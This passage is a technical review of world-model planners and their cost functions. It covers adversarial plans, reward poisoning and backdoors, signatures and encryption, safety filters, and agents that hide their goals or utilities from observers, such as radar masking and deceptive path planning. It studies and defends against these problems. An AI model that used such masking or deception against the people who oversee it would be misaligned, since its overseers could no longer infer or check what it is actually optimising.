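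The longer search sometimes ended in an adversarial plan, one that the world model predicted would work but that failed in the simulator. In some of these cases, CEM had found a working plan in an earlier round and then moved away from it. This happened on three world models with both CEM and MPPI, another planner that samples many candidates.

The predicted cost barely distinguished final plans that failed from those that succeeded. The paper tested it and other scores on problems that CEM had solved in an earlier round, using a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 in one comparison and 0.55 in another. A plan's distance from the nearest training examples did slightly worse than guessing, and no other score was reliable either.

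Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, tested two released models by carrying out plans that their planners had considered but not executed. Choosing actions by predicted cost worked better than choosing at random, but it often meant passing over a successful plan that the search had already found. On PointMaze, a navigation task, the planner succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the best-scoring plan at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the same final batch.

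By the final round, CEM has discarded most of the bad plans, so a random survivor may be nearly as good as the top one. If the plan fails, the agent can take a new image and try again. Zhang and Li credit the high success rate partly to the wide search and to replanning. So an imperfect cost can be good enough in ordinary use, but a high success rate doesn't show that the cost ranks plans correctly.

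Crosby and colleagues attribute such errors to actions outside the training data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) explains that a search can choose such actions because a cost that measures only the distance between the final embedding and the goal doesn't keep a plan close to the recorded actions.

A cost can also be slightly wrong because of a design choice. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang studied planners like LeWorldModel that look H steps ahead but carry out only the first K before planning again. The usual cost scores the predicted scene at step H, which the robot may never reach because it replans first. Suppose a robot plans five steps and carries out two. A plan that moves slowly for two steps and then speeds up gets the same score as one that makes steady progress, as long as both reach the same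 scene at step five, so the robot could move slowly every time.

Scoring the scene at step K instead fixed the planner on Push-T and Two-Room, so the world model was good enough for those tasks and the planner had failed because its cost applied to the wrong moment. Adding up costs along the way helped on a wider set of tasks. Neither change was enough on a harder version of Two-Room with a distant door, where an agent that heads straight for the goal gets stuck. There, the planner succeeded 26.5% of the time with the best embedding-based cost, while a planner that used intermediate waypoints succeeded 78.8% to 92.7% of the time.

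### When a model reverses the order of two policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines what it means for a world model to get the ranking of policies wrong. Let J(π) be the true expected cost of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the cost that the learned model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J(π) < J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) < Ĵ(π)

In other words, π is really better, but the model makes π′ look better. By this definition, the delivery robot's model is exploitable if it predicts a risk of 2.4 on the direct route. The model that underestimates every risk by 20% isn't exploitable, as long as the three routes are the only policies.

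The main theorem applies to much larger sets of policies, provided they include policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that can vary slightly in every direction. For such a set, a learned model must be exploitable unless its costs rank all the policies in the same order as the true costs, or either the model's cost or the true cost is the same for every policy.

The delivery robot example shows why randomness makes a difference. Suppose the robot's model overestimates every risk by 5%. The three routes appear to cost 10.3, 9.1 and 11, so their order is still correct. Now suppose the robot can also choose a policy that takes the long way 55% of the time and the detour 45%.

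| Policy | True cost | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 10 | 10.3 |
| 55% long way, 45% detour | 10.1 | 10.145 |

The direct route is better than the mixture, but the model ranks it lower. By adjusting the mixture, someone can find a reversed pair like this for almost any error in the predicted risks.

The proof generalises this by comparing slopes. At any policy, one direction of change lowers the true cost fastest and another lowers the predicted cost fastest. If these directions differ, some small change lowers one cost and raises the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. The same theorem applies when the reward function is wrong instead of the model, so a slightly wrong cost function also has reversed pairs.

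The theorem is less alarming than the paper's title. A model that doesn't rank every policy correctly has, by definition, either a reversed pair or a false tie. The theorem adds that false ties never occur without reversals. It doesn't establish how large the reversals are, and in the example above the difference is only 0.1. It also doesn't imply that the planner will choose the wrong policy. The robot in the example still correctly takes the detour.

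The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and actions, which excludes planners like LeWorldModel. It doesn't cover short lists of policies either, and nobody has found a general rule for when a wrong model is safe on such a list.

To deal with small reversals, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε, and ignores a reversal unless the true difference and the predicted difference are both larger than ε. It then asks how far ahead an agent can safely plan. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any action. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

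H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ) ]

For example, the tolerance might be 1, the most reward the agent can get in a single step. If the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability, the safe horizon is then 11 steps. If it misplaces at most 0.1%, the safe horizon is about 33 steps, so making the model ten times as accurate only triples how far ahead the agent can safely plan.

No better guarantee is possible from ε and δ alone, because a small constructed example reaches the worst case. But most models aren't the worst case. In the paper's two illustrations of exploitable models, with an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula could rule out only reversals larger than about 8.8 and 8.5. The formula is more useful for understanding why long plans are fragile than for certifying a particular robot. SWAAP, the attack on recorded outcomes,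 also did more damage when its victim planned further ahead.

### Planners that follow the slope

CEM tries many plans and compares their costs. A gradient-based planner instead starts with one plan, calculates how a small change to each action would affect the predicted cost, changes all the actions in the direction that lowers the cost, and repeats. It can do this because the world model is a neural network, so software can trace the effect of every action through it.

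Gradient-based planning is much faster than CEM, but it closely resembles the search for an adversarial image. An attacker uses a network's gradient to find pixel changes that make the network misread the image. The planner uses the gradient of the predicted cost to find actions that lower it, and some of those actions score well only because the world model predicts their results wrongly.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by comparing the outcome a model predicted for a plan with what happened when a simulator ran it. Gradient-based planning produced a clear gap between the two, while CEM showed almost none. On DINO-WM, when the agent carried out a whole plan without replanning, gradient-based planning succeeded 54% of the time on Push-T and 24% on PointMaze, compared with 78% and 90%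 for CEM. Replanning raised the gradient-based planner's success rates to 76% and 68%.

The researchers then tried two ways of retraining the world model. In the first, they ran the gradient-based planner, used the simulator to find the true outcomes of its plans, and added these to the training data. This should have helped if the planner was failing because its plans led to states unlike those in the training data. It made no difference on Push-T or on the navigation task Wall, but it raised success on PointMaze from 68% to 88%.

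In the second, they altered the recorded actions and embeddings slightly, in whichever direction most increased the model's prediction error, and trained the model to predict the correct outcome anyway. This worked much better. All the figures in the table are success rates with replanning.

| Task | Gradient-based, original model | Gradient-based, after adversarial training | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
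| Push-T | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 98% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | 76% | 66% |

Adversarial training also made the cost surface smoother, with fewer false low points and a wider basin around the best plan. Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle was the rough surface rather than a lack of data, and that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient-based planning work. Their results fit the first conclusion, but the second is a strong claim to base on three tasks, one of which did improve with more data.

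Sampling does not make a planner safe. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found adversarial plans with CEM on Wall, one of the tasks in this comparison, using the same family of world model. CEM is harder to exploit because the cost must be underestimated across a region of plans, not just at a single point, but a long enough search can still end up in such a region.

An attacker can mislead a gradient-based planner without such a patch, as long as the cost slopes downwards from the starting plan to a bad one, however narrow the path. Vemprala and Kapoor's drone attack also relied on the victim following a slope, but it worked by making the slope hard to follow.

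### How soon a changed cost takes effect

A reversed or altered cost changes a planner's behaviour at the next replanning step, which for Crosby and colleagues' robot arm could be about a tenth of a second later. Changing the cost is also useful in normal operation, because it lets an agent take on a new goal without training a policy, as *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) notes.

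A trained policy changes only when it is trained again. OpenAI's language model behaved badly only after training on a reversed score, and a normal training run in that project covered 2 million continuations.

Planners and trained policies also recover differently. Once an engineer corrects a planner's cost function, its next plan is normal, though the correction doesn't undo any damage the robot has already done. A policy trained on a false cost function continues to behave badly until someone retrains it or restores an earlier copy. A brief fault in the cost function therefore mostly matters for a planner if it happens while the robot is working, and for a policy if it happens during training.

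Some agents fall between the two. A policy that takes a goal image as input will respond to a false image immediately, much as a planner does. The TD-MPC planners rely partly on a learned estimate of later rewards. If an attacker reversed only the rewards within the plan, that estimate would still favour the original goal, so the two parts of the plan's score would conflict. The agent's behaviour would then depend on which part was larger, and it could change again as the estimate was trained on the reversed rewards.

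## Hiding the cost function from observers

To mislead an observer, an agent must sometimes choose an action that is suboptimal under its own cost function. Suppose the delivery robot, whose true weight on risk is 2, takes the direct route once instead of the detour. The trip costs 10 instead of 9, a regret of 1. An observer who assumes that the robot always takes the lowest-cost route concludes that the weight is at most 1.5, which rules out the true value. But taking the direct route also triples the robot's risk, from 1 to 3.

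Taking the long way is a safer way to mislead the observer. It has a regret of 2 and no risk, and it suggests that the weight is at least 4. However, this false estimate wouldn't stop an attacker from luring the robot down the direct route by hiding some of that route's risk. For a robot with weight w, the attacker has to hide more than 2 − 3/w units of risk. This threshold is 0.5 for the true weight and 1.25 for a weight of 4, so an attacker who overestimates the weight hides more than enough. Deception protects the robot from this attack only if the attacker underestimates the weight, and the robot has to take risks to make its weight seem lower.

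### Moving the true utility to the edge

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, work out how an agent can mislead an observer with the least loss of performance. Their agent is a radar that adjusts its signals to the target it is tracking. The observer is the target, which probes the radar to infer what the radar is maximising and could use that knowledge to jam it.

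As in the shopping problem from revealed preference, each probe α_t acts as a list of prices. Each response β_t lists how precisely the radar measures each part of the target's motion, and the total price α_t·β_t can't exceed 1. Some utility function explains the record if the observer can find numbers u_t and λ_t > 0 such that, for every pair of responses s and t,

u_s − u_t − λ_t α_t·(β_s − β_t) ≤ 0

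Here u_t is the utility of response t, and λ_t is roughly how much utility a slightly larger budget would have added. If response s has more utility than response t, then s must have exceeded the budget when the radar chose t.

An honest radar's true utility always satisfies these inequalities, and its margin measures how far it is from failing them. A utility with a large margin lies deep inside the set that fits the record, so an observer who picks an estimate from the middle of the set will land near it. The radar therefore changes its responses to shrink the margin. Krishnamurthy restated the method in 2025 in three steps:

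1. The radar computes its best responses and the margin M of its true utility.
2. It chooses a masking level η, from 0 for no masking to 1 for the most.
3. It finds affordable responses that lose as little utility as possible while reducing the margin to (1 − η)M or less.

The last step is a nonconvex problem, so the radar may find only a locally best answer.

Suppose the radar makes two kinds of measurement and its utility is √β₁ + √β₂. The target sends two probes, with prices of (1, 2) and (2, 1).

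| Response to first probe | Response to second probe | Utility of each | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.67, 0.17) | (0.17, 0.67) | 1.225 | 0.31 |
| (0.50, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.50) | 1.207 | 0.15 |
| (0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33) | 1.155 | 0 |

The first row shows the honest radar. Halving the margin lowers its utility by 1.4%, and removing the margin lowers it by 5.7%. The first loss is small because utility changes slowly near its maximum. In the last row, the radar hides its preferences by responding to both probes in the same way, which means it no longer adapts to the target.

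The size of the changes needed for masking also depends on the utility function. In simulations with 50 probes, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry found in *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) that a radar with a quadratic utility needed changes about a tenth as large as those needed by a radar with a linear utility.

### When the observer's measurements are noisy

A real observer measures the radar's responses with some error, so even an honest radar may seem to break the inequalities slightly. The observer uses a statistical test that allows for this error. In *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022), the radar chooses responses that make its true utility likely to fail this test, while limiting how much utility it gives up. The table shows results from a simulation with 20 probes and three kinds of measurement,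 in which the observer's test wrongly rejects an honest radar at most 5% of the time.

| Weight the radar gives to masking | Chance that the true utility fails the test | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.93 | 0.05 |

With these prices, an honest radar's utility averages about 1.2 per probe, so a loss of 0.05 is no more than about 5%. The loss doesn't rise steadily, probably because the search settles on local optima. When the observer's test was looser, with an error rate of up to 10% or 20%, the strongest masking made the true utility fail the test every time, but the radar took a larger loss of 0.3 or 0.4.

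The true utility fails the test with probability 0.93, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the observer could still find a different utility that passes and predicts the radar's behaviour fairly well. In the noise-free version, the true utility remains in the set that fits the record, though only at its edge. An observer who keeps the whole set, as Krishnamurthy recommends, would still have the true utility among the candidates.

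The radar also has other advantages in this method. It sees the whole batch of probes before it responds to any of them, and it knows which algorithm the observer uses. The observer doesn't suspect masking. Pattanayak and colleagues leave suspicious observers to future work, and they test the method only in simulations.

An agent may want to hide a limit rather than its utility. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022) consider a radar facing an observer who knows its utility and wants to learn its power budget. The radar hides the budget by deliberately exceeding it by small amounts. That may be acceptable for a power budget, but a delivery robot that hid its risk limit this way would have to take more risk than the limit allows.

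### Deceptive routes

A robot's destination is a simpler secret than its cost function. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) calls a step deceptive if it leaves the observer thinking some false destination is at least as likely as the real one. Every path has a last deceptive point, even if it is the starting point. Close to the destination, deception is no longer worthwhile and the robot should go straight there.

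Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, extended the idea to agents that learn from rewards. Their observer knows all the possible reward functions but not which one is real. For each possible goal, the observer adds up the regret of the agent's moves so far, as if that goal were the real one, and calculates

P(goal) ∝ exp(−regret for that goal)

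If the moves have a regret of 1 for goal A and 3 for goal B, and the goals started out equally likely, the observer gives A a probability of 88%.

The first deceptive agent, based on ambiguity, makes progress towards its real goal but chooses the moves that leave the observer least certain. It drops a false goal once pretending to pursue it would mean moving away from the real one. The second agent, based on irrationality, gives some weight to moves that make no sense for any goal.

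Liu and colleagues scored deception as the probability the observer assigned to the most likely false goal minus the probability assigned to the real one, averaged over the path. A positive score means that, on average, the observer considered a false goal more likely than the real one.

| Agent | Average deception score |
|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, weaker setting | −0.13 |
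| Irrationality, stronger setting | −0.009 |

All three deceptive agents scored higher than the honest one, but every score was negative, which means that on average the observer still thought the real goal was more likely than any false one. The stronger irrational agent scored close to zero, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest agent's. The ambiguous agent took the shortest paths of the three deceptive agents.

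The researchers then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. When people saw only a quarter of the path, their guesses were close to random, even for the honest agent. With three possible destinations and three-quarters of the path visible, they guessed slightly more accurately for the ambiguous agent than for the honest one, though the difference was under three percentage points and probably noise. Deception worked better with five destinations.

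The ambiguous agent needs to know the value of each move for every false goal. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) found that the method fails when the agent must learn these values by trial and error, because it explores the wrong places. The paper's version practises the deceptive behaviour during training and does about as well as an agent with a perfect model. A planner with a world model could avoid the problem by scoring its plans against several goal images, but would need more computation at every step.

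*Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) tests deception against an observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning. The agents can make the observer infer some false reward, infer a particular false reward, or conclude that a real and a false reward both explain the behaviour. In a test with several agents, they kept at least 98% of the best possible total reward under all three kinds of deception.

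Deception loses an agent little reward when it has many nearly equal ways to do its task, and much more when it has to depart far from its best plan. A small loss of total reward can conceal a large change in one component. The direct route raises the delivery robot's cost by only 11% but triples the risk.

### Why randomness may not help

Acting more randomly can reveal more about the delivery robot's preferences. If the robot always takes the detour, an observer can only narrow its weight on risk to a range. If it instead picks routes with probability proportional to exp(−cost), the observer can narrow the weight to a single value, because how often the robot picks each route depends on how much the costs differ. The random choices also add 0.42 to the average cost of a trip.

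Stronger randomness hides the weight for longer. With probabilities proportional to exp(−0.1 × cost), the robot takes the direct route 33% of the time, the detour 37% and the long way 30%. An observer would need thousands of trips to measure such small differences accurately. But the average regret rises to 0.93, nearly the same as if the robot ignored its costs and chose each route a third of the time.

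Randomness is more useful if the robot imitates a different cost function. To appear to have a weight of 1, it would take the direct route 72% of the time, the detour 27% and the long way 1%. More observation would make the observer more confident in the wrong weight. This costs 0.75 per trip and raises the average risk to 2.43, compared with 1.40 when the robot randomises according to its true cost function.

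*Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) similarly finds that an existing method leaves the reward function vulnerable to inverse reinforcement learning. The method makes an agent's actions as random as possible while still earning enough reward. The paper also criticises planners that optimise deception for a single journey, because they can reveal the reward function over many journeys. For example, a delivery robot that takes a different misleading path to the same depot every day will soon reveal the depot's location.

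### What differential privacy protects

Lei and colleagues list differential privacy and cryptography among the main defences for private information in reinforcement learning. But Prakash and colleagues found that the error in their reconstructed rewards didn't depend on the privacy budget ε (a smaller ε means more noise).

The guarantee is narrower than its name suggests. For any two adjacent reward functions R and R′, and any set S of possible training results,

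P(result in S, given R) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, given R′) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. With ε = 0.1, switching from one reward function to the other makes any result at most about 11% likelier, apart from δ. With ε = 10, it could become 22,000 times likelier, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

Prakash and colleagues count two reward functions as adjacent if the Euclidean distance between them is at most 1. The guarantee therefore covers small changes, such as the effect of one person's rating on a recommendation system. It gets weaker as the reward functions move further apart, so it may do little to hide which corner of a grid an agent's goal is in. A useful agent has to act differently for different corners, and an observer can see the difference.

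This explains why a private policy can still reveal its reward, but the experiment is weaker evidence. At the strictest setting, the noise for the neural networks had a standard deviation about 94,000 times the largest effect an adjacent change could have on a training step. A policy trained with that much noise should contain almost no information about the reward, so the reconstructions from neural networks were probably poor at every noise level.

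### Encrypting the planner

An operator who rents a server to do the planning may want to hide the cost function from it. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add or multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The operator sends encrypted measurements, and only the operator's side can read the answer.

*Secure Multi-party Computation for Cloud-based Control* (2019) keeps the server from seeing the equations of motion, the cost function's weights, the measurements, the control limits and the chosen actions. Its encryption scheme allows any number of additions on encrypted data but only one multiplication. *Safety and Security* (2026) uses fully homomorphic encryption, which has no limit on either operation, so a server can evaluate the whole control rule, a polynomial, without seeing any of the numbers.

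Computing on encrypted data is slow, because multiplying encrypted numbers takes far longer than adding them. According to *Symmetries and isomorphisms for privacy in control over the cloud* (2019), simpler schemes that support only some operations have become more popular for control, and an encrypted controller has run an electric motor in real time.

*Variational Encrypted Model Predictive Control* (2026) saves time by doing much of the work in advance. It is also the closest of these designs to a planner like LeWorldModel, because it samples many candidate plans:

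1. The operator encrypts the matrices that describe the control problem and sends them to the server once.
2. The server draws random samples and computes everything that doesn't depend on the machine's current state.
3. At each control step, the server combines these stored results with the current state to produce encrypted plans, along with encrypted measures of how well each one respects the limits.
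4. The operator's side decrypts them, works out the control input and applies the first part of it.

The encryption is approximate, but its errors stay within a known bound. These methods exploit the simple mathematics of conventional controllers, whereas the largest version of RoboJEPA performs billions of multiplications for every prediction and is already slow without encryption.

Encryption doesn't hide the agent's behaviour. The server can't read the delivery robot's weight on risk, but someone on the pavement can still see the robot take the detour. Encryption also doesn't guarantee that the server does the right calculation. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute with numbers it can't read, so a dishonest server could reverse an encrypted cost by multiplying it by −1, without learning its value.

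### Deceiving owners and bystanders

A deceptive robot misleads everyone who watches it, not just attackers. Pedestrians and drivers rely on its movements to judge where it will go next. A robot that heads for one side of a pavement to conceal its destination could easily cause someone to step into its path.

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants knew that the agent might be deceptive. Early in its path, they tended to believe it was heading for a false destination even when it was honest. Liu and colleagues think the participants were probably expecting a trick. This suggests that if deceptive robots became common, people might misread honest ones too.

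Owners are in a better position, because they can read the true cost function and keep a private record of which choices were meant to deceive. Without such a record, deception makes attacks harder to spot. If the delivery robot takes the direct route, an engineer can't tell from its behaviour whether the robot is misleading an observer or whether an attacker has hidden some of the risk. The record would also need protection, since an attacker who could edit it could pass off an attack as a planned deception.

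These objections matter less for a military radar, whose only observer may be an enemy, than for a robot in a street or a warehouse. A robot that works around people could limit itself to deceptions that add no risk, such as taking a longer route. But this limit would rule out the deceptions that best protect it against an attacker who hides risk.

### Secrecy when the weights are public

Secrecy is most useful when the cost function itself is worth protecting, for example because it contains people's private ratings or reveals where a valuable delivery is going. Secrecy can also slow an attacker down, because someone who doesn't know how heavily the robot weighs risk has to guess how much tampering is enough.

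Hiding the cost function is a poor main defence, because many attacks work without knowledge of it. Concealing two units of risk on the direct route works for any weight in the observed range. The robot that lured another into a trap and the drone that made others crash both did so without access to the weights in their victims' cost functions.

LeWorldModel's cost formula and encoder weights are already public, and these are what an attacker needs to design a false goal picture. Operators could keep their own copies of such models private, but they can't make a published model secret again. Someone who plants a backdoor in a model before publishing it already knows its weights.

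Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a key, which the owner can replace if it leaks. A goal picture is more like a key than the weights are, because the operator can choose a new picture for each task and an observer may need to watch most of the task to work out what it shows. Keeping the picture secret would make it harder for an attacker to make slight changes to it, because they would need the original. But secrecy wouldn't stop someone with access to the channel from replacing the picture.

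## Protecting the cost function and limiting the damage

A digital signature lets a robot detect that someone has replaced its goal picture, which keeping the picture secret doesn't do. The operator uses a secret key to compute a signature from the picture, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key. If even one pixel has changed since signing, the check fails and the robot can refuse the task. The same method protects the cost function's code, its weights and the world model's file.

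The signature should also cover a task number or a timestamp. Otherwise an attacker could resend yesterday's goal picture, whose signature would still be valid, and the robot would put today's cup where yesterday's went.

Liu and colleagues recommend authentication for the software that carries messages between a robot's components, along with checks on updates and a way to undo them. These ordinary computer security measures almost certainly work against the tampering they are designed to counter.

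But a signature shows only who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. If a model's publisher planted a backdoor, the signature will still be valid, and further training may not remove the backdoor. Accuracy tests may also miss tampering. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lambert et al. altered the last layer of a dynamics model. A simulated controller using the altered model performed much worse, although the model predicted recorded data as well as before.

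An authentic model can also do harm if its inputs are false. In an experiment by Rathbun et al., which Wang and colleagues also describe, the attacker left DINO-WM's weights alone and corrupted some of the starting images for a policy's practice runs. The policy learned to respond to a trigger, although a check of the model file would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a signed cost function of time + 2 × risk will still send the delivery robot down the direct route if someone hides that route's risk.

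### A cost that nobody can change

Yann LeCun's 2022 design for autonomous machines makes part of the cost permanent. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that the cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a broken safety rule. The critic is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost.

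An attacker couldn't poison the intrinsic cost with false labels, because it doesn't learn, but could still train the critic, which does, to predict that a dangerous plan will cause little discomfort. The intrinsic cost would register the damage only when it happened.

It is also unclear what the permanent part should contain. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* responds to Steven Byrnes, who argues that LeCun's architecture has an unsolved technical alignment problem. Nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would make a highly capable agent care about people or stay under their control. LeCun's paper suggests components, such as discomfort when a nearby person is in pain, but gives no formula.

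Suppose engineers asked people to rate how happy others look in video clips, trained a network to predict the ratings, and then froze it as part of the intrinsic cost. The network would misjudge some unfamiliar scenes, and a planner's search would tend to find plans that lead to those scenes. Freezing the network would prevent attackers from altering it, but would also make its mistakes permanent. The reply to Byrnes suggests untested changes to the architecture that might solve such problems.

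This objection matters less for a delivery robot. An engineer can easily write a permanent penalty for high contact force or an overheating motor without having to describe human values.

Byrnes sketched a version of the intrinsic cost that takes video frames as input, while one reader of his argument thought it would take the world model's internal representation. LeCun's paper supports the reader's view, since it describes the input as either the current state estimated by the perception module or a future state predicted by the world model. The planner can use the cost to compare futures only if the cost accepts predicted states.

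If the encoder keeps learning while the cost function stays fixed, a number in its output that once indicated contact with a person may come to mean something else. An attacker who changes the encoder can therefore change what the cost function penalises without modifying the function. Freezing the encoder too would prevent this, but the agent would then find it harder to adapt to new surroundings. A bumper switch wired directly to the motors doesn't need an encoder, but it reacts only after the robot has hit something.

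### Learning from rewards that may be false

If a cost has to be learned, can the agent allow for the possibility that some of its data are false? Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that without further assumptions, the answer is mostly no. In their model, a state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

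where C_s is whatever corruption occurs in that state. The cause could be an attacker, a software bug or a faulty sensor.

Suppose an agent has 100 steps and can spend each on one of two actions. The reported reward is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, but someone may have swapped the two. If the agent always takes the same action, it risks a regret of 100, whichever action it picks. Choosing at random gives an expected regret of 50 whether or not the rewards were swapped, and no strategy has a better worst case.

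Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption makes the observed rewards identical. Whatever the agent does, its total true rewards in the two worlds add up to the number of steps, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. An agent therefore can't detect a complete cost reversal from its reward signal alone.

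To get positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that some states, such as those in the laboratory, are known to be uncorrupted, and that only a limited number of others are corrupt. Even then, agents that use probability theory to compensate for the corruption can have nearly the maximum regret.

Better data can help an agent detect a false reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a place only by going there, so it has nothing to check a false reward against. If the delivery robot's supervisors also rated recorded trips from the depot, their ratings could expose a false signal on one of the roads. Of the methods Everitt and colleagues compared, the safest were learning values from stories and semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the reward for only some of its experience.

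Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of the squared edits, that makes the target policy score higher than every other policy by a chosen margin. The agent sees only the false rewards, but it can work out which true rewards such an attacker would have turned into them. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across those possible true rewards.

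The calculation is short for the delivery robot. The attacker wants it to take the direct route and uses a margin of 0.5.

| | Direct | Detour | Long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Cost after the smallest attack | 9.25 | 9.75 | 11 |
| Possible true cost | 9.25 + α | 9.75 − α | 11 |

The robot sees only the second row, but it knows the margin. The detour loses by exactly 0.5, as it would if an attacker had changed the costs as little as possible. The long way loses by 1.75, so the attacker had no reason to change that route's cost. The true costs therefore have the form in the last row, where α is zero or more.

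If the robot always takes the direct route, the true cost could be very high, because α has no upper limit. If it always takes the detour, the cost could be as high as 9.75. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, α cancels out and the average cost is 9.5 whatever the attacker did, which is the lowest worst-case average the robot can achieve.

The robot's cost would be 10 without the defence and 9 without an attack, so the defence removes half of the cost the attack adds. It doesn't restore safety, though, because the robot still takes the direct route half the time and its average risk is 2 instead of 1.

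Banihashem and colleagues guarantee that the defended policy's true score is at least as good as its score under the false rewards. Here both costs are 9.5. In a simulated chain of four states, the undefended agent had a true score of −0.42, the defended agent scored 0.03, and the best possible policy scored 0.34. (The caption that gives these figures appears to swap the undefended agent's true and false scores.)

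The guarantee depends on the attacker changing the costs no more than necessary. Suppose the attacker cuts only the direct route's cost, from 10 to 8.5, which is a larger change by this measure. The robot still tosses a coin, but it expects an average cost of 8.75 when the true average is 9.5, so the guarantee fails. If the attacker leaves a margin of 0.6 and the robot checks only for a margin of 0.5, the robot finds no sign of an attack and takes the direct route.

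The robot could instead look for any margin up to some limit, as Banihashem and colleagues suggest for cases where the agent doesn't know the attacker's margin. But with a limit of 1, it would treat its true costs of 10, 9 and 11 as suspect and toss a coin even without an attack. The defence can also do worse than trusting the false rewards in some environments. The theory covers finite sets of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to LeWorldModel.

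### Keeping safety apart from the task

A separate safety rule can limit the damage when the task cost is wrong. Suppose the delivery robot refuses any route with a risk above 2. If an attacker reverses the risk term in the robot's cost function, the direct route has the lowest cost, at −2, but the rule excludes it. The robot then takes the detour, because its cost of 5 is lower than the long way's 11.

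The rule should apply to each trip rather than to an average. An average risk of 1 could mean that every trip has a risk of 1, or that one trip in 100 has a risk of 100.

Many dangers are hard to describe in a formula, such as spilling the contents of a bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier to recognise failures from a world model's embeddings. Its output ℓ(z) is negative if the embedding z shows a failure. They then compute a safety value:

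V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(f(z, a)) }

Here f(z, a) is the world model's prediction after action a, and the maximum is over the available actions. V is negative if the robot has failed or will fail whatever it does. For example, if a robot is one metre from a staircase and needs two metres to stop, it hasn't fallen yet, so ℓ is positive, but V is already negative.

At each step, the filter predicts the result of the robot's intended action. If V would still be well above zero, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a separate safety policy takes over and chooses the action that keeps V as high as possible.

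Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets. They trained the world model, a version of DINO-WM, on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the bag spilled. They then trained a bad task policy on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so that it learned to lift the bag from the wrong end. This policy spilled sweets in 73.4% of trials on its own and in 26.4% (4 of 15) with the filter. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet.

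A good policy performed the same with and without the filter, dropping one sweet in 15 trials in both cases. The filter also compared well with other methods in a simulation where an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The table shows the results of 50 trials.

| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
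| Filter on estimated risk, looser limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Filter on estimated risk, stricter limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Nakamura and colleagues | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The bad policy resembles a planner whose cost has lost its safety term, so these results suggest that a filter could limit the damage from some attacks on the cost. But the experiments had no attacker. A filter also prevents only the failures its classifier has learned to recognize, so it would not stop a false goal picture from making the robot leave a block harmlessly in the wrong place.

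A more serious weakness is that the filter and the planner may use the same world model. If the delivery robot's model predicts a risk of 1 on the direct route, the planner gives the route a low cost and the safety rule allows it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that any assurance extends only to what the world model and classifier learned from their data. When they trained a model of a simulated car without examples of right turns, the filter wrongly marked places as unsafe if the car had to turn right to escape. That error made the filter too cautious, whereas an attacker would try to make it mark unsafe places as safe.

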